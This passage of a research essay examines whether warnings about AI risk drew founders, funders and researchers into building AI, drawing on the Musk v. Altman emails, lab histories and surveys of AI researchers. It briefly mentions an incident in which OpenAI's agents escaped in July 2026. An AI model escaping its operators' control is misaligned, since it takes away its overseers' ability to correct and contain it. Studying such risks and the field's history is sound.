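The people in these models are also far more rational than those who run AI companies. They know the odds, update their beliefs by the rules of probability and try to maximize a payoff the modeler has specified. The models leave out the lab head who discounts a warning because he dislikes the person who gave it, and the researcher who changes careers after reading one.

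The largest omission is the entry effect. Ding, Roussel and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh all fix the number of competitors at two before anyone issues a warning. Armstrong and colleagues can add teams and compute how much worse the odds become, but they set the number by hand, and nothing that happens in the race can change it. None of these models can represent a founder who reads a book about the dangers of AI and concludes that he should build it first, as some of those behind OpenAI may have done. In the fixed-point example, an accurate warning doubled the risk only because of entry, and the 0.5 that produced the doubling was invented.

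## What founding documents show about who was drawn in

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning that AGI would probably kill everyone, had done more than anyone else to accelerate it. Altman credited him with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get money when few investors took the idea seriously, and being "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He added that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

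The philosopher Émile P. Torres quotes the statement in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* and thinks Altman was right, though partly taunting Yudkowsky. Torres also argues that there would probably be no race to build AGI without the people who warned about it.

Yudkowsky tells part of the same story himself in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where he and Soares recount how DeepMind's founders met their first big investor through his circle. But he did not share Altman's view that the result deserved a prize. The month after Altman's statement, he called in *Time* for governments to shut down the large computer clusters used to train AI. Readers of LessWrong, the online forum he founded, were divided. One replied that nobody should blame Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity for Hiroshima. Another thought OpenAI's founding did owe something to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.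 Several asked what else someone who saw the danger could have done, since nobody can organize against a threat without describing it.

Altman knew his own reasons for starting OpenAI, but he was writing more than seven years later about one of his company's harshest critics. Emails from the time are better evidence, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made many of them public. For the other labs, the evidence is mostly histories and interviews.

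### DeepMind

Shane Legg was part of Yudkowsky's circle long before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He wrote for SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in 2001, and Yudkowsky's nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, gave him a prize for his research. The singularity is the hypothetical point at which recursive self-improvement takes AI far beyond human abilities. Hagey (2025) describes in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* how Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten the singularity and only later came to expect disaster.

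In 2006 Yudkowsky, the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the promise and dangers of AGI. Legg and Hassabis spoke there in 2010, when they were looking for money. According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. The New York Times' *Ego, Fear and Money* describes Hassabis arriving at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco townhouse and realizing he had "hit pay dirt". Thiel invested $1.85 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested the following year.

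These events support Altman's claim about funding, but they provide little evidence about the effect of warnings. Legg already wanted to build AGI and mainly needed an introduction. He also knew the argument that AGI was dangerous. In 2011, a year after starting DeepMind, he wrote on LessWrong that it was his "number 1 risk for this century". Thiel liked the investment partly because it was contrarian, according to LessWrong's *Book review* of Mallaby's history. Only Tallinn's money is clearly connected to a warning, because Yudkowsky's blog posts had convinced him that AGI could be an existential risk.

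An enthusiast with the same contacts could have made the same introduction, and Yudkowsky had built much of his network while he was an enthusiast. It is hard to say what would have happened without his warnings, because in 2010 the people who took AGI seriously were largely the same people who discussed its dangers.

Their help may also have been hard to replace only briefly. By late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing more in DeepMind because the work had become too expensive and too mainstream. DeepMind struggled to raise enough money and sold itself to Google in 2014. If a contrarian investor like Thiel considered the field mainstream by 2012, other investors would probably have followed soon. But DeepMind had a two-year start by then, and its sale to Google gave Musk and Altman the rival they would organize against.

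### OpenAI's emails

Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, and both met Bostrom in 2015. That year Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he ran, with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

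Altman's reasoning assumed that AI was dangerous, that nobody could prevent it, and that some developers would handle it better than others. Bostrom's book argues at length for the danger. Altman gave no argument in his email that AI was unstoppable, and he preferred another developer because he distrusted Google. A reader who was just as frightened but thought governments could stop AI would have had no reason to start a lab. The assumption that AI is unstoppable could also be self-fulfilling, because AI becomes much harder to stop if everyone who fears it starts building it.

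In June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The lab would create the first general AI and spread it widely, which he thought was the safest option, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". They had also been discussing a public letter in favor of regulation. Altman advised releasing it once the lab was under way, when he expected more people to support it. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

The most direct evidence of the entry effect is a private email from that November, a month before the launch, listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Musk told Altman that he would give the lab as much time as was useful, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla. If he really believed AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat", he wrote, "then action should follow belief". He gave the danger of AI as his reason for helping to build it.

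It is less clear which danger Musk meant. Bostrom worried mainly about a machine that no one could control, while the emails are mostly about one controlled by the wrong person. Musk proposed the name "Freemind" for the lab to contrast it with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the other co-founders, told him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They noted that he feared Hassabis might create one, and said they had the same fear about Musk.

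Someone who fears that the winner will control the world has a strong reason to enter the race, and so does everyone who distrusts them. If they instead fear that no one can control a superintelligence, they gain by building it first only if they can make it safer than others would. The warnings seem to have convinced the founders that a great deal was at stake, and the founders seem to have added their own views about whom to trust.

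### Recruits, rivals and a warning from Hassabis

Musk told Altman that the "whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. In their draft of the opening paragraphs, they promised to benefit humanity, without any obligation to make money, and admitted that the pay would be low, but they did not mention extinction.

Some recruits gave up a lot to join OpenAI. Brockman wrote in February 2016 that Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding team, had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab. OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 plus stock in Y Combinator. When Altman heard in December 2015 that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers, he told Musk that the team felt they had "do the right thing" on their side, but he also asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The sense of mission apparently made up for part of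 a pay cut.

Most of these people were already AI researchers, and several came from Google or had offers from Facebook and DeepMind. OpenAI therefore mainly moved them between employers, which strengthened a new competitor more than it enlarged the field. Higher salaries may still have drawn others into AI later.

Three weeks after the launch, Hassabis wrote to Musk to warn him about OpenAI's promise to publish its research. He called the approach "actually very dangerous" and linked to a blog post by Scott Alexander. As a competitor, Hassabis had his own reasons to object. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup." The warning did not change what OpenAI did in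 the short term. When the company later became more secretive, it was following a plan that Sutskever had already accepted in private, though commercial pressure would have pushed it the same way.

Musk's circle once discussed slowing the race, but only by slowing their rival. In February 2018 his aide Shivon Zilis wrote that there was little chance of a good future "if someone doesn't slow Demis down". Musk doubted that he could do so in any meaningful way.

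OpenAI also needed more money because it aimed to match Google. Musk wrote in December 2016 that making it a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because the "sense of urgency" was lower than it should be. Two years later he told Altman that competing would take "billions per year immediately or forget it". In 2020 Altman defended an exclusive license for Microsoft by telling Musk that OpenAI could not keep up with DeepMind without many billions of dollars. A small nonprofit founded out of fear of Google's power had moved toward another powerful company because it feared losing to Google.

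### What the 2026 trial added

Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". Page, Google's co-founder, had supposedly used the word to mean someone who favors humans over digital life. Musk said this happened in 2015, after he worried that Page was not taking AI's risks seriously.

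The emails suggest that this is at best part of the explanation. The New York Times history opens at Musk's July 2015 birthday party, which Page attended. If the two men had their argument there, it came after Altman had proposed the lab in May and Musk had accepted his plan on June 24. Altman also had his own reasons. Hagey reports that Thiel had discussed DeepMind's progress with Altman, and that Thiel's complaints about technological stagnation had already led him toward funding ambitious technology, including AI.

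Musk had an incentive to emphasize safety in court, because his case depended on the claim that he had funded a charity for humanity's benefit. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had simply lost a power struggle and now ran a competing lab. The 2015 emails are more reliable because nobody wrote them for a jury, although the two sides chose which ones to use as exhibits.

The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates* and The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). The court therefore never decided why its founders started OpenAI.

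Anyone relying on OpenAI's launch announcement would have overestimated how much money the founders' fears had brought into AI. OpenAI announced $1 billion in commitments because Musk thought the planned figure of $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI has since said that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

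### Anthropic and the scaling of language models

Dario Amodei was worried about AI before he had a job in the industry. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites as evidence a 62-page record of a strategy discussion between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others, dated October 27, 2013. In 2017, when he was leading safety work at OpenAI, Amodei told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed that the labs form a coalition to avert such a race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

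Alexander uses this history to rebut the charge that company heads invented their fears to help their companies. But it also fits the claim that such fears can draw people into the industry. Amodei's fears did not keep him out and may have helped bring him in, though a record of what he discussed in 2013 doesn't show why he later took a job in AI.

Musk has said that Amodei and the six colleagues who founded Anthropic with him left OpenAI because they had lost trust in Altman. Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million, and contributed $25 million himself, according to Salon. Other early money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major donor to effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a leading danger. Many of Anthropic's first employees also belonged to it.

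Anthropic drew more heavily than any other frontier lab on people who feared AI. They supplied its founders, much of its early staff and much of its first money. But the founders were already building advanced models at OpenAI, and without Anthropic they might have stayed there, scattered to other labs or left the field. The most certain effect of their departure was to add a competitor, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a competitor usually makes the race more dangerous.

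Some critics who share Amodei's fears think he and his colleagues did more damage before they left OpenAI. They argue that OpenAI's safety researchers drove the rapid scaling of language models, which means training ever larger models with ever more data and computing power. Much of their evidence comes from the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI.

In Hao's account, Amodei's team began in 2017 to train AI on people's judgments about which of two attempts at a task was better. They started with a simulated figure doing backflips. Amodei wanted to apply the method to a system that could discuss human values, but the language models of the day were too weak, so he worked with Alec Radford, who had developed GPT-1, to build the much larger GPT-2. His researchers also worked out "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, training data and computing power.

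Larger models could worsen the dangers that OpenAI had warned about with GPT-2. Amodei's answer was to scale up as fast as possible but delay the release. For GPT-3, he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. Alexander describes Amodei as so anxious that he constantly called the work too dangerous to release. Both descriptions can be true, because Amodei was eager to train larger models but cautious about releasing them.

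The researchers had several defenses. They expected another company to scale up language models soon if OpenAI did not. They thought a lead over less careful competitors would give them time to make a model safe before releasing it. They also could not test ways of teaching human values to a model that barely understood language. Their defenders can add that Sutskever, Brockman and Altman supported scaling for their own reasons, so the decision did not depend on the safety team alone.

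The argument about a lead looks weakest in hindsight. It depended on OpenAI keeping its methods and models private, but the team published the scaling laws, and OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. DeepMind responded by putting more resources into language models. Within months, Amodei and several colleagues, who no longer trusted OpenAI, had left to start a rival, and any lead they had built stayed with OpenAI.

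### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk incorporated a new AI company, xAI, on March 9, 2023, about two weeks before the pause letter appeared. He signed the letter that month and announced the company four months later. The letter therefore cannot have given him the idea for xAI, and signing it did not stop him from launching the company.

In July 2026 Musk told the editor of *The Economist* that he had backed OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, but that OpenAI and then Anthropic had accelerated AI, which he had not intended. He said he could either be sad about this or join in. In The News International's summary, he concluded that every path now leads to faster development. His admission is somewhat credible because it reflects badly on his own decision. It is also a convenient excuse for the owner of xAI, since it makes his latest entry into the field look unavoidable.

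Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and launched Safe Superintelligence the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said that safe superintelligence would be the company's only product, and that this would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. The name and the plan suggest that the founders thought superintelligence would be dangerous if built carelessly, yet they responded by starting another company to build it.

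OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI's leadership. Musk distrusted both Google and OpenAI by the time he started xAI. This distrust, combined with fear of AI, led them to start new labs, each of which gave the others another rival to worry about. Fear alone might have led them to join the most careful existing lab or to campaign against building AGI.

### Whether the warnings made AI arrive sooner

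The record offers good evidence that warnings shaped who entered the field and how they organized their companies. The warnings helped motivate Musk and Altman, persuaded Tallinn to invest, and influenced the people who founded and staffed Anthropic. Altman also proposed in 2015 that OpenAI's board should have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

It is much harder to establish whether warnings made powerful AI arrive sooner, because large companies were already investing in it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Musk's testimony that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI. According to Brockman's emails, in early 2016 Google was paying the researcher Ian Goodfellow $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year, and Facebook was paying another researcher $800,000.

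A company did not need to fear AI to enter the field. Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, called Musk's fears of AI "hysterical" in 2016, while his company was building a large AI lab.

In a July 2017 email to Musk and Brockman, Sutskever argued that the earliest ideas about neural networks had been right and had needed only modern hardware. Given enough computing power, he thought, researchers would find the right algorithms. He expected hardware to become ten times faster each year for four or five years. Sutskever was asking for money to buy chips, and some of his other forecasts were badly wrong, including that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. But if he was broadly right about hardware, somebody would have built powerful language models eventually.

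A simplified example shows how much sooner a new entrant might reach a given scale. Suppose computing power is the only obstacle and a dollar buys *r* times as much of it each year. A company willing to spend *m* times as much as anyone else will reach that scale log *m* / log *r* years before the others can afford it. If hardware improves tenfold a year, as Sutskever expected, a company that spends ten times as much gains one year, but if hardware only doubles each year, it gains 3.3 years. The effect of an eager new entrant therefore depends heavily on how fast costs are falling, and it would be larger if the entrant's success persuaded others to spend more.

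Hardware was also not the only obstacle, since Google could probably have attempted something like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Google's main AI group, Google Brain, had about 100,000 graphics chips, while OpenAI had 600. By that estimate, Google had ten times as many chips as OpenAI later used for GPT-3, although many were presumably older and slower. Google's researchers had also invented the transformer, the design on which the GPT models are based.

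Hao reports that neither Google nor anyone else put unlimited money into scaling until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Google's head of AI research had urged his division to combine its computing power for one giant model, but its leaders declined. Meta's leaders turned down a similar request from their researchers. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for the technology without explaining clearly what it would be good for.

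The companies least moved by warnings entered AI early but were slow to scale up language models, while OpenAI, founded partly out of fear, scaled them quickly. This is the best evidence that the warnings made powerful AI arrive sooner. One critic guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later. But the comparison covers only a handful of companies, and they differed in other ways. OpenAI was small and had no profitable business to protect, and Meta's chief AI scientist thought that scaling was bad science. OpenAI's founders might also have started an ambitious lab without reading Bostrom, since Altman was already interested in AI. If so, little of OpenAI's effect would be due to the warnings, even if the critic is right about its size.

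Some defenders of the warnings argue that it was worth accepting a faster race to have labs whose leaders take the danger seriously. Without the warnings, they say, the heads of the leading companies would probably be assuring everyone that AI is harmless, and a coordinated halt would be even less likely. Critics reply that capable models would have alarmed leading scientists anyway, and that governments could have listened to those scientists whatever the companies said. Hinton's change of mind supports the critics, but the progress that prompted it came partly from labs whose founders had heard the warnings and decided to build AI.

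## What researchers say moved them: interviews and surveys

Most AI researchers have left no public record like the emails of OpenAI's founders, so students, social scientists and campaigners have asked them what they believe and why. People often misremember why they changed course, and nobody can check most of these recollections against documents from the time.

### Why people signed the pause letter

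Soon after the pause letter appeared in March 2023, two MIT students emailed 143 early signatories to learn why they had signed it (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023, *Why They're Worried*). The 143 included the first hundred with public email addresses and nearly all those from MIT. The students received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

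Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Most did not fear the apocalypse the letter warned of. They worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. All of these signatories, however, thought AI was moving too fast.

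Researchers who signed the call for a pause did so mainly to get attention for their concerns. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. James Koppel, who worried most about extinction, said he would do a lot to "convince one person to take AI risks more seriously". Others hoped to help the developers, whom they saw as trapped by competition. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought a pause unlikely partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop, the central problem in the assurance game.

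Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". He believed the labs had slowed down, but conceded that nobody could know whether they would have rushed even more without it. Perilli thought people with a chance to deliver AGI first would never let a group of researchers stop them. Neither man claimed to have seen a lab's plans, so their disagreement shows only that two signatories judged the letter differently.

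In light of these interviews, the letter's 50,000 signatures look like weaker evidence of support for a pause, and a lab head who knew why people had signed would have had good reason to discount them. The labs' failure to pause is also a poor test of whether the letter worked, because many signers would have considered it a success if it had moved regulators and the public. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was very small, and that it was biased because it left out everyone who had refused to sign.

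### What an hour's conversation changed

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 people, most of whom, unlike signatories, had not already been persuaded. Of the 97, 92 had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes an early batch of the interviews, for which Gates emailed people without an introduction, paid them, and talked to each for 40 to 60 minutes.

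Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that it is difficult to make an advanced AI pursue what people actually want, which is known as the alignment problem. The second was Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* about self-preservation and power. About 76 percent of the researchers had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment, the central problem of Bostrom's book, which had come out eight years earlier. They were divided on whether either argument was sound. Some thought that developers would solve the alignment problem in the course of their ordinary work, or that tests and human oversight would catch a dangerous system in time.

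Gates contacted them again five to six months later. Fifty-one percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. So most of those who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs did not report doing anything new at work because of it.

Both figures are probably too high as a guide to the effect of public warnings. A private conversation, unlike an open letter, lets a researcher raise objections and hear replies. Interviewees also judged the effect themselves and reported it to the person who had interviewed and paid them. Gates said that the invitation did not mention AI safety, which should have limited one source of bias. But he also said that very few people replied, and that those who did tended to be friendly. There was no comparison group of researchers who had not been interviewed, and some interviewees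 might have changed their minds in those months anyway. A "new action" could be anything from reading a paper to applying for a job at a frontier lab.

### How worry became a career

Someone convinced by a book still needs a salary, colleagues and a problem to work on. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe the growth of a community that could provide these. They trace the community to effective altruism and the study of existential risk, and examine four ways it developed and spread its ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

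These influences can reinforce one another. A student may meet the argument on a forum, conclude from a forecast that there is little time, and ask a career adviser what to do. She may then find a research topic in a paper and compete for prizes that offer money and recognition before she has a job. She can now also apply to a training program such as the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars program in Berkeley, which gives newcomers a start in safety research.

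The route can also lead to a job at a frontier lab. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with roots in effective altruism, ran the 2017 interview in which Amodei described his fear of an arms race. Alexander's link to the interview includes the message that the world needs AI researchers and an offer to explain how to become one. A listener could have come away from the same interview with both a warning about a race between labs and advice on joining one.

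Ahmed and colleagues criticize this community's influence and point to other researchers who work on the harms AI already causes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related complaint, that the worried researchers avoided academia's problems by building their own institutions but may have lost some of its strengths. If so, a newcomer might hear the case for danger many times from people who all learned it in the same place, and mistake this for independent agreement.

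Such institutions make the entry effect more plausible because they help people act on their beliefs by finding jobs. But describing them cannot show how many people would have gone into AI anyway. A gifted programmer who found her first lab job through an effective altruist forum in 2018 might otherwise have found one through a university department. The forum could still have affected which lab she chose and whether she worked on safety.

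### Whether the field became more worried

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was released in 2026 and reports a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Alexander, over half of them gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to be a higher priority. He adds that most were academics with no company affiliation, so they had no product to promote.

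The previous round makes it doubtful that "over half" is a sign the warnings of 2023 had worked. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of the four wordings had a median answer of 5 percent, and the fourth, which asked about people failing to control advanced AI, had a median of 10 percent.

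If Alexander's figure comes from the fourth wording, it has hardly changed from 51 percent. If it comes from one of the others, the median has at least doubled. Even a doubling could exaggerate how much opinion changed, because people tend to answer in round numbers. For example, the median could be 5 percent when 49 percent of respondents say 10 percent or more and most of the rest say 5 or less. If two in every hundred respondents then moved from 5 to 10, the median would become 10, even though the other 98 had not changed their minds.

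| When asked | Respondents | Chance of extinction or a similar outcome | Want safety research prioritized more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,580 | Over half gave at least 10% | 72% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording | 70% |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording | 69% |
| 2019 | 524 | Not asked in the same form | 68% |
| 2016 | 352 | Median 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome | 47% |

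The best before-and-after comparison is between two AI Impacts surveys. AI Impacts ran its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) between June and August, and asked nearly identical questions the following year, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction all came between the two surveys. The median estimates of risk stayed the same, and the share of respondents who wanted more priority for safety rose by one percentage point.

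Researchers had instead changed their minds about when powerful AI would arrive. DailyAI reports that the date by which they saw an even chance of machines matching people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Many of them apparently took the new models as evidence that powerful AI was closer, but not that it was more dangerous. If the letters had persuaded the field as a whole, estimates of risk should have risen.

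The big rise in support for safety research came after *Superintelligence* and the first open letter, but before any of the warnings of 2023. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report that support rose from 47 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in their own 2019 survey. Even this rise is hard to interpret, because they reworded many questions and described AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A researcher could support all of that to stop a chatbot from inventing legal cases, without considering the risk of extinction.

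AI researchers as a group did not back the pause letter's request either. In the 2023 survey, seven months after the letter appeared, about 35 percent of researchers wanted AI to progress more slowly, about as many wanted it to progress faster, and 27 percent were content with the current pace, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers*. Three times as many wanted "much faster" progress as wanted "much slower" progress.

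Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The two results are not directly comparable, because a researcher can want the frontier labs to slow down and still want the rest of AI to speed up. The new poll also followed the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and calls for a slowdown from the labs' own leaders, so it would be hard to separate the effect of warnings on any shift from the effect of the incident.

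### Who answers, and what the question suggests

Only about 15 percent of the people whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part. One reader, in a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI had ignored the invitation. Suppose that 40 percent of those who replied gave at least a 10 percent risk. The true share among everyone invited could then be anywhere from 6 percent, if no one else would have given that answer, to 91 percent, if everyone else would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the answers alone cannot rule them out. Grace and colleagues tested for bias by comparing participation across groups of researchers and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits they could observe, such as where someone works, but less reassuring about how worried people were before they were invited.

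A poll at Harvard gives some idea of the effect of stronger self-selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had come to hear about the danger put the risk at 50.5 percent on average before the event began. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 percent. Self-selection explains only part of the gap, because the audience was not made up of AI researchers and answered more than two years later.

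Any bias may have changed between rounds, which would distort comparisons between years more than a steady bias would. After 2023 the subject was in the news, and worried researchers might have become more eager to respond, or tired of being asked. AI Impacts also recruited from two conferences in 2022 and six in 2023. Each round surveyed a new sample instead of following the same people, so if the boom after ChatGPT drew thousands of enthusiasts into the field, they could have offset an increase in concern among those already there.

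Critics also object that asking people to put a number on extinction itself promotes the idea, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. AI Impacts got similar results from several wordings, but all of them mention extinction, so they could share the same bias. The objection applies less to the 2016 survey. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), respondents divided 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with extinction only as an example of the worst. The median for the worst was still 5 percent, well below the 20 percent that someone with no opinion might have given each outcome.

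Only 29 percent of the same respondents thought that one of the main arguments for worry, the argument for an intelligence explosion (runaway recursive self-improvement), was likely to be broadly correct, and 50 percent thought it unlikely. A respondent could therefore assign some probability to catastrophe while doubting the best-known account of how it would happen.

### Working at a lab while fearing what it builds

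Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) came closer than surveys of conference authors to reaching the people who set the pace at frontier labs. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier labs and four who had left them. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the labs were.

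So fear of this technology is common among people working on it. That fits the entry effect and other explanations equally well. For example, researchers may join for the science or the money and become worried once they see what unreleased models can do. Field and colleagues asked about risks and remedies, but not why people had taken their jobs. Their sample also probably leans toward the worried because of how they recruited it. They invited 182 people, looked for people who had written about self-improving AI, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, some of them from the Berkeley training program.

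One interviewee, a start-up founder, doubted that such fears had much influence on company decisions. The founder said that many researchers think mainly about superintelligence, but that the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and so have to show investors growing revenue.

The comments that signers attached to *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 offer some clues about what moves people inside the industry. Dawn Song cited her own tests, in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. Stephanie Chan wrote that progress over the past few years had "surprised [her] again and again", even as she kept updating her predictions, but she also mentioned that leaders such as Hassabis had publicly supported the ability to slow down. The technology itself seems to have been the main source of their alarm, and other people's statements seem to have made it easier for them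 to speak. But the organizers chose which comments to display, and engineers may prefer to credit their own observations over a book they read when they were young.

In September 2026 Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, released video testimonials from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Jerusalem Post published Reuters' account of them as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Neel Nanda, a current research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, a current member of OpenAI's staff who works on alignment, said the labs were "racing each other, kind of blindfolded".

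People who worry about AI have long argued about whether to work at the labs. Those in favor say that the labs will build advanced models with or without them, and that someone inside can study the most capable systems, argue for caution before a release, and later tell the public what she saw.

Opponents reply that a worried employee still helps her employer. Her work may make a model more useful as well as safer, and her presence can reassure recruits and regulators that somebody responsible is in charge. The job may also change her more than she changes the lab. Staff in the Palisade videos said that labs celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that before she left in 2024 the company was becoming more siloed and its direction harder to influence. That year, after Leike and others resigned, critics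 urged 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI, but it kept listing some safety roles there.

Much of the dispute is about what would happen if a worried person turned the job down. If the lab would hire someone equally skilled instead, she does little harm by accepting, but she also does little good unless she would use the position differently from her replacement. The case for joining is therefore strongest for jobs in which her concern would affect the work, such as deciding whether a model is safe to release. It also depends on her staying concerned after several years of making friends at the lab, being promoted and earning company stock.

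Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, disagrees that a lab can do little on its own. He thinks the companies exaggerate how much the race is purely a coordination problem, and that a company that believes its work is very dangerous should "just slow down". If a company accepted this, its worried staff would have much more to do. Otherwise, it could keep employing them without changing course.

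Other worried employees have quit. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI when he left in 2024, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in stock. Paul Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. These employees acted on their beliefs as well as stating them, but their departures do not show what the labs did next. If the most worried people keep leaving, the people left making decisions will be less worried on average.

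## Money, staff and computing power devoted to safety

A donor or lab that takes a warning seriously should be willing to put resources into addressing it, and people are less likely to misremember their budgets than their motives. But people disagree about what counts as safety work, and the labs, which have most of the money, rarely say how much they spend on safety.

### From $10 million to more than $1 billion

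The Future of Life Institute used Musk's 2015 gift to pay for outside research. In its first round of grants, it gave about $7 million to 37 projects, mostly at universities. Some of that money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

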